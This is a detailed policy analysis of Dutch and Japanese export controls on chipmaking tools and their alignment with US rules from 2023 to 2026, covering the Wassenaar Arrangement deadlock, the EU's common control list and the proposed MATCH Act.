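Japan's METI amended its own list through an ordinance issued on 8 July 2024, which took effect on 8 September, a day after the Dutch order. The ordinance revised seven of the 23 chip-tool entries from 2023. METI said it had considered other countries' latest controls and wanted a level playing field, a phrase that points to a commercial motive for alignment. A company that needs a licence for a machine its foreign competitor can ship freely will press its government either to relax the rule or to get the competitor's government to copy it.

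Japan took 296 days to match the American rule of October 2023, if its revised thresholds count as a match. Counting them is generous, because Japan had controlled most of these tools before the United States did and was adjusting details.

The ordinance also added items outside chipmaking tools. Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items* lists them in English:

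- quantum computers, and circuits that work at the very low temperatures these computers need
- scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, with software that can generate layered chip-design files
- technology for designing or making gate-all-around transistors, which surround the current-carrying channel on every side and appear in the newest chips

The United States brought in its own controls on advanced technologies through a framework of September 2024, after Japan had issued this ordinance.

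### The December 2024 rule and its 33 exempt countries

On 2 December 2024 the United States brought foreign-made chipmaking tools under the foreign direct product rule, a step it had avoided in 2022 and held in reserve during the talks with the allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that its earlier controls had worked but that Chinese buyers were still getting tools made abroad with American technology.

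The rule's country-wide provision covers the most advanced tools when they go to China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Its named-buyer provision covers a broader range, including less advanced equipment, when the customer is one of 16 organisations that the bureau singled out on its Entity List. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), nine of the 16 were among 140 additions to the list and seven were already on it.

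Both provisions reach far into foreign supply chains. They cover a tool if its maker directly used certain American technology or software, if the factory that produced it relied on major equipment derived from such technology, or if it contains a component from such a factory. The bureau concluded that chip factories everywhere use American tools, so it told exporters to presume that any listed machine containing even one chip is covered. Because modern chipmaking tools all have electronic controls, foreign toolmakers have almost no way to avoid coverage by redesigning their machines.

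An exemption protected the allies. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries whose exporters need no American licence under the country-wide provision and generally none under the named-buyer provision. They are 25 EU members (all except Cyprus and Malta), Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

The bureau reasoned that these governments belong to multilateral export control bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and have the legal authority to control the relevant tools, but it did not require them to have used that authority. This was more generous than the October 2023 exception, which applied only once a country had listed the machine, or than Estevez had suggested in 2022, when he offered exemptions to countries with similar controls. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from the first day, before either had published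 a rule to match the new American one.

The weakness of exempting countries in advance is that a government that already has the exemption gains nothing by adopting the controls. This hardly matters for most of the 33 countries, which make few of these tools. Washington was probably relying on private assurances from Japan and the Netherlands, and both governments published new controls within months. The bureau also kept some leverage because it could remove a country from the list by amending its regulations.

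The exemption depends on both where a shipment starts and who owns the exporter. A Chinese-owned company in Germany does not qualify. A Japanese toolmaker's subsidiary in Malaysia also does not qualify if it ships an advanced tool to China from there, unless Malaysia adopts an equivalent control. This makes it harder for toolmakers to avoid controls by moving production abroad, as some Japanese chemical firms did in 2019.

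### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2025

The Dutch published their next controls 44 days after the American rule took effect. The order, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), goes well beyond lithography. It adds several deposition tools, including some that lay down molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time, and two kinds of cleaning tool. It also covers inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or less on 300 mm wafers, and systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. Two further entries concern lithography machines indirectly:

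- equipment designed to raise the hourly output of a controlled immersion scanner by at least 1%
- software that uses computer models to improve the mask patterns for DUV lithography

The entry on output matters because China already has many of these scanners. A factory that cannot buy another may still be able to get more wafers from the ones it owns, but an upgrade that increases their output now needs a Dutch licence.

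Japan published a draft on 31 January 2025, 16 days after the Dutch order. CSIS's *January 2025 Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2025) describes it as tightening restrictions on testing and measurement equipment, design software, materials and chips, in more technical detail than before. The comment period ran until 1 March. Because the amendment added new categories, this time it required changes to cabinet orders as well as a METI ordinance. METI dates the cabinet order to 28 March and the ordinance to 3 April. Both took effect on 28 May.

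Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan's 2025 Advanced Semiconductor Export Control Amendment and All-Destination Licensing*, compared the old and new texts. The additions include etching and deposition tools, fast annealing tools, and imprint machines, which press a pattern into a coating instead of printing it with light. Japan also added chips for advanced computing and cooling equipment for quantum devices. Japanese media reported 21 new items, but Hamamoto could not find that number in METI's documents or match it to the final text. A South Korean report counted 22 types of chip equipment alone. Such totals are a poor guide to how strict a list is, since a single entry may cover one product or dozens.

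The Japanese and Dutch texts both control modelling software for DUV masks and inspection tools that find defects of 21 nm or less on wafers of 300 mm or more. Officials could hardly have arrived at the same figures independently within 16 days, so they must have been comparing drafts, probably with the Americans, before December.

The alignment lag from the December rule was 120 days for the Netherlands and 177 for Japan. Many exporters did not have to comply with the American changes until 31 December, and the lags from that date were 91 and 148 days.

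But several entries in the Dutch order answer the American rule of October 2023, not that of December 2024. The United States had controlled the following since 17 November 2023:

- tools that grow tungsten or molybdenum selectively without a barrier layer
- tools that use remotely generated radicals (highly reactive particles) to deposit films of silicon and carbon
- tools that remove polymer residue and copper oxide before copper deposition
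- tools for the dry removal of oxides or contamination from a surface

For these four, the Dutch lag was 501 days. The delay may have had little effect if Dutch companies sold few such machines, but it shows that a single figure for a whole round can be misleading.

Japan amended its controls again on 14 November 2025, and the changes took full effect on 14 February 2026. The amendment added three goods for all destinations, none of which is a chipmaking tool. METI lists them as peptide synthesisers, certain metal and alloy powders, and reprogrammable modules.

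### Servicing, components and named buyers

By 2025 the three governments' item lists were much closer than in 2023. Their controls on services, supplies and particular customers were not.

The Americans moved part of the way towards the allies on servicing. Their October 2023 rule narrowed the limit on US persons to avoid unduly keeping Americans from working for companies based in closely allied countries. This helped Dutch and Japanese toolmakers with American engineers, but it brought the two sides closer by loosening the American rule. In December 2024 the bureau warned exporters to be suspicious of customer requests to service machines altered for more advanced production. The Dutch and Japanese amendments contain no comparable warning.

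The Dutch gained new control over servicing in September 2024. Their control list also covers specially designed parts, so once they added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, such parts for the scanners already in China needed Dutch licences too. A Bloomberg report that the government might let some licences lapse prompted two members of parliament to ask Klever how many licences for parts were running for China and how many would expire that year. She declined to answer, saying that the cabinet did not comment on individual licences for specific destinations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the Dutch have used this power.

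A larger gap remained in the controls on components for China's own toolmakers. The United States restricts supplies to Chinese companies that are developing chipmaking equipment, and in December 2024 it widened the range of equipment covered. A Dutch or Japanese supplier can still sell an ordinary, unlisted component to a Chinese toolmaker in most circumstances. The US rules also made an exception from November 2023 to the end of 2025, when a temporary licence let toolmakers from the United States and friendly countries keep having certain parts made in China to give them time to find other suppliers.

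Japan does keep a list of foreign organisations, but it works differently from the American one. Japan added 42 names in February 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to WorldECR's *Japan updates WMD proliferation control list with 42 new entities* (2025), and Hamamoto counts 835 after a revision in the autumn. A Japanese company supplying a listed organisation must apply for a licence unless the goods clearly will not help develop weapons of mass destruction. The list is not an embargo, as Baker McKenzie's *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation, etc* explains. An ordinary etching tool for a listed chipmaker might need no licence if the exporter can show that its use is harmless.

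Japan moved partway towards the American approach in October 2025, when it tightened its controls on unlisted goods. Exporters must now apply for a licence if they confirm that certain goods will be used for conventional weapons, or if the customer's background raises concern. METI's *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) names integrated circuits and inspection equipment among the goods. The controls still depend on a connection with weapons, so sales to many plants that make advanced chips might not trigger them.

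### South Korea, Taiwan and Germany

The United States did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan from the December rule, though both make chip equipment. Project Blue's *US tightens regulations for 140 semiconductor companies* lists both, along with Israel, Malaysia and Singapore, as places whose equipment the rule covers. The bureau's stated reasons fit Taiwan, which is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement, better than South Korea, which is. Either the bureau doubted that South Korea had the necessary legal authority, or it wanted a firmer commitment before granting an exemption.

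South Korea can still earn an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, and even without one it gets lighter treatment than Taiwan. It belongs to a group of favoured countries in American export law, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) shows. For sales from South Korea to the 16 named Chinese buyers, the rule requires a licence for only one group of tools, which includes the older immersion scanners. A Taiwanese company selling from Taiwan to the same buyers needs a licence for a much broader range. Equivalent Taiwanese controls would remove the American requirement for the most advanced tools but not for this broader range.

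Koreans were also watching for a commercial opening. A Korean trade security institute published reports on the new Dutch and Japanese controls in February 2025, and Asia Business Daily asked in the headline of *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* whether there was an opportunity for Korea. This revived the old fear of backfilling, in which another country's suppliers replace the restricted sales. The December rule limits the opportunity by requiring American licences for Korean tools, but this imposes American law on an ally, which the arrangement with the Dutch and Japanese was designed to avoid.

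The United States exempted Germany without requiring it to adopt matching controls. Germany makes no rival to ASML's scanners, but German firms supply essential parts for them, including the optics, so Berlin's decisions could matter for components. The Dutch list does not bind a German company that exports directly from Germany. Berlin can require licences for the same items under EU law, and the European Commission added to the common EU list in 2025, but the American exemption gave Berlin no extra reason to act.

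### Did practice make the group faster?

The table tracks the later rounds using the same milestones as the first. The numbers in brackets are days since the American rule took effect.

| Milestone | Netherlands, older scanners | Japan, 2024 revision | Netherlands, 2025 | Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | No public date | No public date | No public date | No public date |
| US rule in force | 17 November 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 |
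| Political understanding | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Published national rule | 6 September 2024 (294) | 8 July 2024 (234) | 15 January 2025 (44) | 3 April 2025 (122) |
| Entry into force | 7 September 2024 (295) | 8 September 2024 (296) | 1 April 2025 (120) | 28 May 2025 (177) |
| End of permitted shipments | When old licences expire | No public date | When old licences expire | No public date |

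The Dutch lag fell from 329 days in the first round to 295 in the second and 120 in the third. Japan's lag rose from 289 days to 296, then fell to 177. These figures suggest that the group did not learn to act faster until the third round, when both lags fell sharply.

All the time saved between the 2023 and 2025 rounds came before publication. In 2023, Japan published its draft 175 days after the American rule, but in 2025 it took only 60 days. The Dutch cut the time to a published order from 266 days to 44. The legal stage after publication was no faster. Japan took 114 days to bring its published draft into force in 2023 and 117 in 2025, and the Dutch gave 63 days' notice in 2023 and 76 in 2025.

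Experience probably explains some of this. By the third round, each ministry had a list to amend, officials who knew the technology and companies used to applying for licences. Timing may explain as much, because the United States let more than a year pass between its second and third sets of tool controls. If it spent part of that year settling thresholds with the allies, as the shared figures in the Dutch and Japanese texts suggest, the negotiation was still long, but most of it took place before the date from which the lag is counted. Nobody has published the date of the first request, so we cannot tell whether the whole process became shorter.

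Even on that reading, Washington had improved its method. In 2022 it had published first and negotiated the details afterwards. Agreeing on the text beforehand leaves Chinese companies less time to buy between a public warning and a binding allied rule. The Dutch could have shortened that time further by giving one day's notice, as they did in September 2024. Their January 2025 order would then have taken effect 45 days after the American rule instead of 120.

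The improvement was limited to adding machines to control lists, which Dutch and Japanese ministers can do with little or no help from parliament. By the end of 2025, neither country had adopted anything equivalent to the American controls in the three areas where Kevin Wolf had predicted gaps in February 2023: services, named Chinese companies and supplies for Chinese toolmakers. Faster drafting could not close these gaps, because the two governments had not agreed that such controls were needed.

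## The same items in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the routes around its deadlock

In March 2023 the Dutch trade minister promised to propose her chip-tool controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where a listing would have committed 42 governments. She doubted that the members would reach consensus, and by the end of 2025 they had still not listed the tools. By then, however, most members were controlling at least some of the tools without the Arrangement's approval.

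### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Arrangement replaced the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies used during the Cold War to keep arms and advanced industrial goods from communist countries. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit group NTI, CoCom existed from 1950 to 31 March 1994. It had 17 members, including the Netherlands and Japan, and about 30 staff in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. It had no treaty or charter, but its members shared an adversary. The Toshiba Machine sales that led Japan to amend its export law in the 1980s broke CoCom's rules.

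In April 1993, the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. CoCom's members began negotiating a successor that November, and the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted its founding document 32 months later, in July 1996. Russia joined, and the members no longer targeted a common adversary. They aim instead to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere, as Brockmann explains in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a 2022 review for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. A control meant to hold back China's chip industry fits that aim awkwardly, even if Russia does not object.

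Wassenaar members also lack the power CoCom members had to block one another's exports of listed items. Each member decides alone whether to grant a licence. Adding an item to the lists, however, requires consensus among all 42 members, so a single objection can stop it. NTI's statement that no member can veto changes to the lists is therefore misleading.

### How an item reaches the list

Each year, member states propose new entries and changes to old ones. Brockmann counts 105 proposals for 2022. An Experts Group works on the technical wording and a General Working Group deals with policy. The plenary, which normally meets each December, then decides. Its decisions bind members politically but not legally, so each government has to change its own law.

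Under their own criteria, members should consider whether countries outside the group supply an item, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively. Few products meet these criteria better than immersion scanners. Two companies in two member states make nearly all of them, and a short formula identifies them.

Writing an agreed entry into law usually takes most of a year. The EU's 2025 list reflected the regimes' 2024 decisions, according to the University of Liège, and took effect 345 days after the December 2024 plenary. The next list took effect on 20 November 2026, 351 days after the December 2025 plenary. The United States was slightly faster with the December 2019 plenary's entry on software for designing EUV masks, which it added to its own rules ten months later, on 5 October 2020.

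Opposition from industry can stretch this stage to years, even when Russia plays no part in the delay. In December 2013 the members agreed to control intrusion software, which defeats a computer's protections to extract data. The United States published a draft rule on 20 May 2015, 532 days later. Technology companies and security researchers objected that it would stop them from finding and fixing flaws, and in March 2016 the US government acknowledged that the members had to renegotiate the text. American controls took effect only in March 2022.

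Meeting only once a year also slows changes to the Arrangement's control lists. The Arrangement cancelled its 2020 meetings because of COVID-19 and kept the 2019 lists in force, so a proposal that narrowly failed in December 2019 had to wait two years for another chance. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

### What happened to the proposals of 2022 and 2023

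Wassenaar members still agreed on some changes in their 2022 review, after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. They agreed to add entries for supersonic flight technology and some submarine motors, and to update others on lasers and high-performance computers. They did not agree on quantum technologies or additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

The 2023 plenary again failed to agree on the main emerging technologies. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on certain quantum technologies, according to *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's SIPRI review of that year, which cites remarks by Alan Estevez. Spain's proposal on quantum computers and the Dutch proposal on chip tools also failed. Both countries already had national controls. The first EU compilation of national lists, published that October, contained only the Dutch and Spanish lists, according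 to VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023).

The Arrangement does not publish proposals or objections, so the evidence about Russia comes from officials and researchers on the other side of the dispute, who agree with one another. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a summary of 2025, attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto, and EU officials have said the same. But Russia's stated reasons are not public, and neither is its response to the Dutch text. The Dutch minister predicted a Russian block eight months before the plenary met, but that is not evidence that one occurred.

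Russia had a clear motive to block new Wassenaar entries, because any of them could become another restriction on Russia. Brockmann notes that Western governments drew on the regimes' control lists when deciding which goods to withhold from Russia after the invasion. CSIS lists Russia's aims in the Arrangement as keeping its international status, preventing the body from turning against it and blocking proposals that might harm its interests.

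Russia still let some items through, however, including some related to electronics. The 2023 plenary added controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components. In December 2024, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), members added technology for making the metal powders used in 3D printing and clarified an entry on coated wafers for chipmaking. SWP, a German research institute, wrote in 2023 of a "freeze" of the Arrangement. That is accurate for the most contested new technologies, but members have kept updating the rest of the lists.

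The December 2025 plenary updated entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no chip tools among the changes. Japan chaired the plenary and the Netherlands chaired the Experts Group. They are the two allies with the greatest interest in chip-tool entries, but chairing the meetings did not let either country get around an objection. The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026.

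### Slow even without a veto

The Arrangement would have been slow even without Russia. Brockmann expected proposals on quantum technologies and additive manufacturing to need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation". Part of the difficulty is technical, because a precise description of a fast-moving technology can become outdated before 42 governments approve it.

If Russia had not objected to the Dutch chip-tool proposal of 2023, the plenary of 30 November 2023 could have adopted it at the earliest. If EU law had then followed as quickly as it did after the December 2024 plenary, the control would have started around 9 November 2024, 764 days after the American rule of October 2022. If the members had instead needed three years, they would have listed the tools in December 2025, and EU law would have followed in November 2026, about 1,500 days after the American rule.

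The actual Dutch order took 329 days. The Dutch could have shortened the Wassenaar route by writing a national rule as soon as the plenary agreed, but the plenary did not meet until 90 days after their order took effect. Speed alone was therefore reason enough for the three governments to act outside the Arrangement in 2023. The veto mattered more afterwards, because it kept the Arrangement from extending their controls to the other members.

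It is harder to say whether all the others would have agreed. The members include India, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye, and the chip-tool controls were plainly aimed at China. By 2025, though, support was broad. The EU presented many of the blocked items as commitments its member states had accepted within the Arrangement, and 26 of the 42 participants are EU members.

### National lists and the American framework of September 2024

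From 2024 many members introduced the blocked controls one by one. According to CSIS, France adopted controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors on 2 February, the United Kingdom on 11 March, Canada on 19 June and Italy on 1 July. The British government wanted to address weaknesses in the multilateral system, and Japan described its own measures as a supplement to the Arrangement.

These governments had a common starting point because their experts had already discussed controls on these technologies in Vienna. In a June 2026 paper, SIPRI counts such discussions among the Arrangement's continuing uses. The Arrangement has failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, but it has given members a place to discuss controls that they and the EU later adopted on their own.

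On 6 September 2024 the United States added controls on quantum computers, some chip equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors and additive manufacturing. Under a licence exception created by the same rule, American companies can ship an item without applying for a licence if the destination country controls that item as the United States does. At first, 11 countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered. Nine were European, and the others were Japan and Australia.

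The exception works item by item. A country that has adopted the matching control on quantum computers but not the one on 3D printers would qualify for the computers alone. Its companies and laboratories then get American quantum equipment with less paperwork, but still wait for licences for the printers. This gives its government a reason to adopt the missing control, which the December 2024 exemption for 33 countries did not provide.

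For some of these technologies, the United States followed its allies, acting 217 days after France and 60 days after Japan issued its ordinance. The usual alignment lag would be negative in both cases. It would also be little guide to who had led, because American officials had been promoting quantum controls in the Arrangement before any of these rules existed.

CSIS saw the licence exception as more flexible than a traditional regime but pointed to two weaknesses. Governments need to know which companies currently work in each field, or important producers will remain outside the controls. The United States could also return to applying its own law abroad if partners failed to adopt matching rules. Within three months, the United States had extended its law to foreign chip tools.

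The Dutch added a second national list that autumn. In *Nationale exportcontrolemaatregelen voor hoogwaardige en sensitieve technologieën*, Klever (2024) told parliament on 18 October that the main reason was national security and that only a few companies would need licences. Klever also argued that the measures would preserve a level playing field, since other countries had announced or adopted similar ones.

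### The EU's common list

The EU could not simply do the same for all its members. Its common control list, Annex I of the dual-use regulation, normally repeats what the international regimes have agreed. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), drawing on a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that the European Commission held that the EU had no authority to adopt common controls independently of those regimes, except on cybersurveillance. The Commission's reason was that the member states belong to the regimes and it does not. A Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement therefore also kept items off the EU's common list.

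In a factsheet, the European Commission (2024) complained that "certain members" were blocking decisions in the regimes and that EU countries were not coordinating their national lists before adopting them. In a January 2024 white paper, it suggested using its existing power under Article 17(1) of the regulation to amend the common list by a delegated act, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, so the EU would not need new legislation.

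That May, ministers asked for further work on adding items temporarily to reflect "commitments accepted by the Member States" in the regimes, as Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* reports. This wording offered an answer to the legal problem, because EU members that accept a text in Vienna have made a commitment even if Russia blocks it, and the Commission can write that commitment into EU law. The method still depends on the Arrangement, because the member states accept the text there.

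The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. The list includes quantum computers, advanced computing chips, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes the adoption as the first time since the 2022 invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. The list took effect on 15 November, 661 days after the white paper.

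The common EU control on the newest immersion scanners started 806 days after the Dutch order and 1,135 days after the American rule of October 2022. Both figures fall within the 764 to roughly 1,500 days that a Wassenaar listing might have taken without a veto. The route around Wassenaar therefore probably bound all 27 EU countries no more slowly than an ordinary listing would have, and any later EU update could use the same method.

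### What stayed on the Dutch list

The Netherlands then had to remove from its own lists the items that the EU list now covered. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) includes a conversion table that matches old Dutch codes with new EU ones and an annex of the items that remained under Dutch control alone.

| Item on a Dutch national list | Position from 15 November 2025 |
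|---|---|
| Newest immersion scanners (overlay of 1.50 nm or less) | EU list |
| All items on the second national list, of October 2024 | EU list |
| Older immersion scanners (overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm) | Dutch list only |
| Equipment that raises a controlled scanner's hourly output by at least 1% | Dutch list only |
| Seven deposition entries, including one for molybdenum and ruthenium | Dutch list only |
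| Two kinds of cleaning tool | Dutch list only |
| Systems that find wafer defects of 21 nm or less, or measure overlay to within 0.5 nm | Dutch list only |
| Software for modelling DUV masks | Dutch list only |

The second national list, which matched what many other countries were adopting, moved to the EU list in full. The items that remained under national control came mainly from the later rounds with the United States and Japan. The ministry did not explain the split, but timing is probably part of the reason. The Dutch published most of the remaining entries in January 2025, which left other EU governments little time to accept them in the Arrangement before the Commission adopted its list that September.

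The next EU update supports this explanation. The Commission announced it on 14 September 2026, and it included further commitments that member states had accepted within the Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the software company AEB, lists equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers among the additions. The update took effect on 20 November, 598 days after the Dutch began controlling molybdenum and ruthenium tools on 1 April 2025.

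Neither account mentions the older immersion scanners. If only the Dutch list still covers them, the practical effect is small, because ASML is the only company in the EU that makes them. But the Netherlands then has to defend the control alone when China or ASML's customers complain. The parliamentary briefing quotes the Commission's view that the lack of a common EU voice "exposes individual Member States to geopolitical pressures".

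The handover went smoothly. The Dutch order appeared on 24 November 2025 and applied retroactively from 15 November. Customs officials converted existing licences, so companies did not have to reapply. Two products on the EU list were new to Dutch law, but the ministry knew of no Dutch company that made or exported them.

### The costs of going around the Arrangement

Separate lists make more work for exporters and leave gaps between countries. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries whose national lists on emerging technologies may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. CSIS reports complaints that smaller companies struggle to follow the lists. The Commission warned of "forum shopping", in which a company moves an item to an EU country that does not control it and exports it from there. In April 2025 the Commission recommended that governments coordinate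 their lists, but Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists* notes that every step was voluntary. National lists still existed in July 2026, when the Commission published another compilation of them, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

These gaps matter little for ASML's scanners, which are too large to move through a second country unnoticed. They matter more for cleaning tools or quantum components, which are smaller and come from more suppliers.

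A national list also has less influence abroad than the Wassenaar list. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel do not belong to the Arrangement but have adopted similar controls, and they have less reason to copy a Dutch list.

Governments may also learn less from one another. Members of the regimes share information about licence refusals and attempts to buy goods illegally. SIPRI argues that controls adopted outside the regimes disrupt information sharing and the joint assessment of new technologies. It gives no example of a sale that went ahead because of this. But if the Netherlands refused a licence to sell a deposition tool to a Chinese plant and did not tell Japan, a Japanese official might approve a similar tool for the same plant.

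The effect on legitimacy is the hardest to judge. The regimes' controls apply to all countries and rest on shared security aims, so they are easier to defend than controls aimed at a rival. China and several developing countries argue at the United Nations that the regimes unfairly restrict peaceful trade, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted its third resolution on the subject. SIPRI fears that controls serving one country's strategic interests will strengthen this criticism and encourage other countries to use export controls for coercion, as China has done with critical minerals.

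The danger is real, but the chip-tool controls are not the only cause of the criticism. China had long-standing reasons to dislike the regimes. Its application in the 2000s to join the Arrangement stalled because members worried about its proliferation record. SIPRI also favours preserving the regimes and has presented its work at their meetings. Even so, it has found in its reviews that they have kept functioning and that nobody has made a serious effort to dismantle them.

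### Proposals for a successor

In January 2024 American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which could mean expelling Russia or continuing without it. Expulsion looks impossible because, according to CSIS, the Arrangement has no procedure for it and all 42 members, including Russia, would have to agree. An attempt might also drive out other members. The nearest precedent CSIS offers is the trade bloc Mercosur's indefinite suspension of Venezuela in 2016.

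Others want a new body of the countries that produce the most important technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* notes that some American policymakers and experts favour smaller groups of like-minded states because consensus is hard to reach. CSIS describes a possible group modelled on the G7 that would also include South Korea, Australia and the Netherlands. Its members could share information and decide more quickly than 42 governments can.

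A new body could also agree on when to refuse licences, which Wassenaar leaves to each government. *Written evidence submitted by Kevin J. Wolf to the UK Parliament* explains that in 2022 the allies adopted a common policy of denying licences for controlled goods to Russia. Until then the standard had been "national discretion". The allies also began controlling goods that only the United States had controlled before. A similar agreement on China would do more to align Dutch and Japanese practice with American practice than another round of list entries.

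But the allies agreed on Russia because it had invaded a neighbour, and they have no such agreement on China. CSIS reports that European governments are wary of any regime that openly targets China, because it could threaten their trade. Many countries' laws also refer to the Wassenaar lists, so closing the Arrangement could weaken controls that already work. Starting again would also take time. Negotiations to replace CoCom took 32 months, while relations with Russia were improving.

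SIPRI suggests reviewing China's stalled applications to join the Arrangement and two other regimes. Membership might bring China's own export controls closer to international standards and weaken its complaint that the regimes exclude it. But it would also give China a veto over the chip tool controls meant to restrain it.

Governments have kept the Arrangement and adopted the blocked texts on their own. VDMA, a German engineering association, called for this in 2024, and the EU largely did it in its 2025 list. SIPRI found in June 2026 that proposals for alternatives had gained little support. The current method preserves the existing lists and needs no new treaty, but it depends on officials continuing to meet and draft texts together. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced their contact with foreign governments.

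## The 2026 dispute over the MATCH Act

The Dutch and Japanese controls still had gaps in their coverage of servicing, specific Chinese companies and supplies for Chinese toolmakers. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close these gaps. It would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools, after which the United States would apply its own controls to their companies. By early December the Dutch cabinet and parliament were both lobbying against the bill, and congressional leaders were preparing to put it into the annual defence bill.

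### American policy after December 2024

The demand came at an awkward time because the United States had relaxed part of its own policy. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, pointed out that the executive branch had not substantively updated its controls since December 2024. It had spent the past year arguing over whether to sell China the H20 and H200, two of Nvidia's AI chips. By December 2026 Washington was allowing H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by then, but in its latest quarter it earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips.

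There is a coherent case for selling chips while withholding tools, since a country with the tools can learn to make its own chips instead of depending on foreign sellers. But in 2022 the United States showed its allies that it would give up sales of its own. A policy that lets Nvidia sell AI chips while ASML and Tokyo Electron give up tool sales puts more of the cost on the allies.

In August, Semafor listed the White House among the opponents of the MATCH Act and two related bills on AI chips. Faisal reports that a year earlier the White House had backed Nvidia's campaign to remove a similar chip measure from the defence bill. When the EU complained about the MATCH Act, the White House replied that the bill was Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official cited in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). The allies had negotiated the January 2023 understanding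 with officials who could keep it private and adjust its terms, but in 2026 they had to deal with legislators who were writing the terms in public.

### What the bill would require

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the US Senate on 13 April 2026. The bill contains two kinds of control.

The first applies to the whole of China and other "countries of concern". Exporters would need a licence to sell or service certain tools anywhere in such a country, and officials would have a policy of refusing it. The controls cover tools that no country of concern can make well enough or in large enough numbers. "Large enough" means 75% of the demand from all these countries together. "Well enough" means that an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be as willing to use the tool as the market leader's product. Whatever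 officials conclude from these tests, the list must include:

- all DUV immersion machines
- tools that etch and fill through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the layers of stacked memory
- cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures
- cobalt deposition tools

The second item could directly affect AI chips, because a shortage of stacked memory was the main limit on Huawei's output in the 2026 forecast.

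The countrywide controls would exempt plants in China that foreign companies already own, but not plants that foreign companies build there after the bill becomes law.

The other kind of control applies to particular buyers. It covers every Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips and every facility of SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and all Chinese toolmakers. These buyers would lose access to servicing and to both ordinary and advanced tools. Together, the two kinds of control would close all three gaps that Kevin Wolf predicted in 2023.

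The definition of a covered buyer includes any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with one of those firms. Read literally, it could cover the European plants of a chipmaker that shares a research project with Hua Hong. The senators probably did not intend this, but it shows why an ally might want to negotiate the wording.

Servicing includes almost any help with a machine, in person or remote, from repairs and software updates to training and maintenance advice. The table shows the bill's timetable, assuming the president signs it on 31 December 2026.

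| Days after enactment | What must happen | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The Commerce and State Departments list the tools and facilities | 1 March 2027 |
| 90 | They brief Congress on the talks and name countries that have not matched the controls | 31 March |
| 150 | Commerce issues the American controls; both departments certify each ally's position | 30 May |
| 180 | They report to Congress on every country's controls | 29 June |
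| 240 | Latest date for the certificate if they use the one-time waiver | 28 August |

On day 150 the two departments have to certify one of two things about each ally that makes such tools. Either the ally has put matching controls into effect, or diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially harm American security. In the second case, the Commerce Department must issue regulations that:

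- bring the ally's tools under American jurisdiction and stop their sale to China
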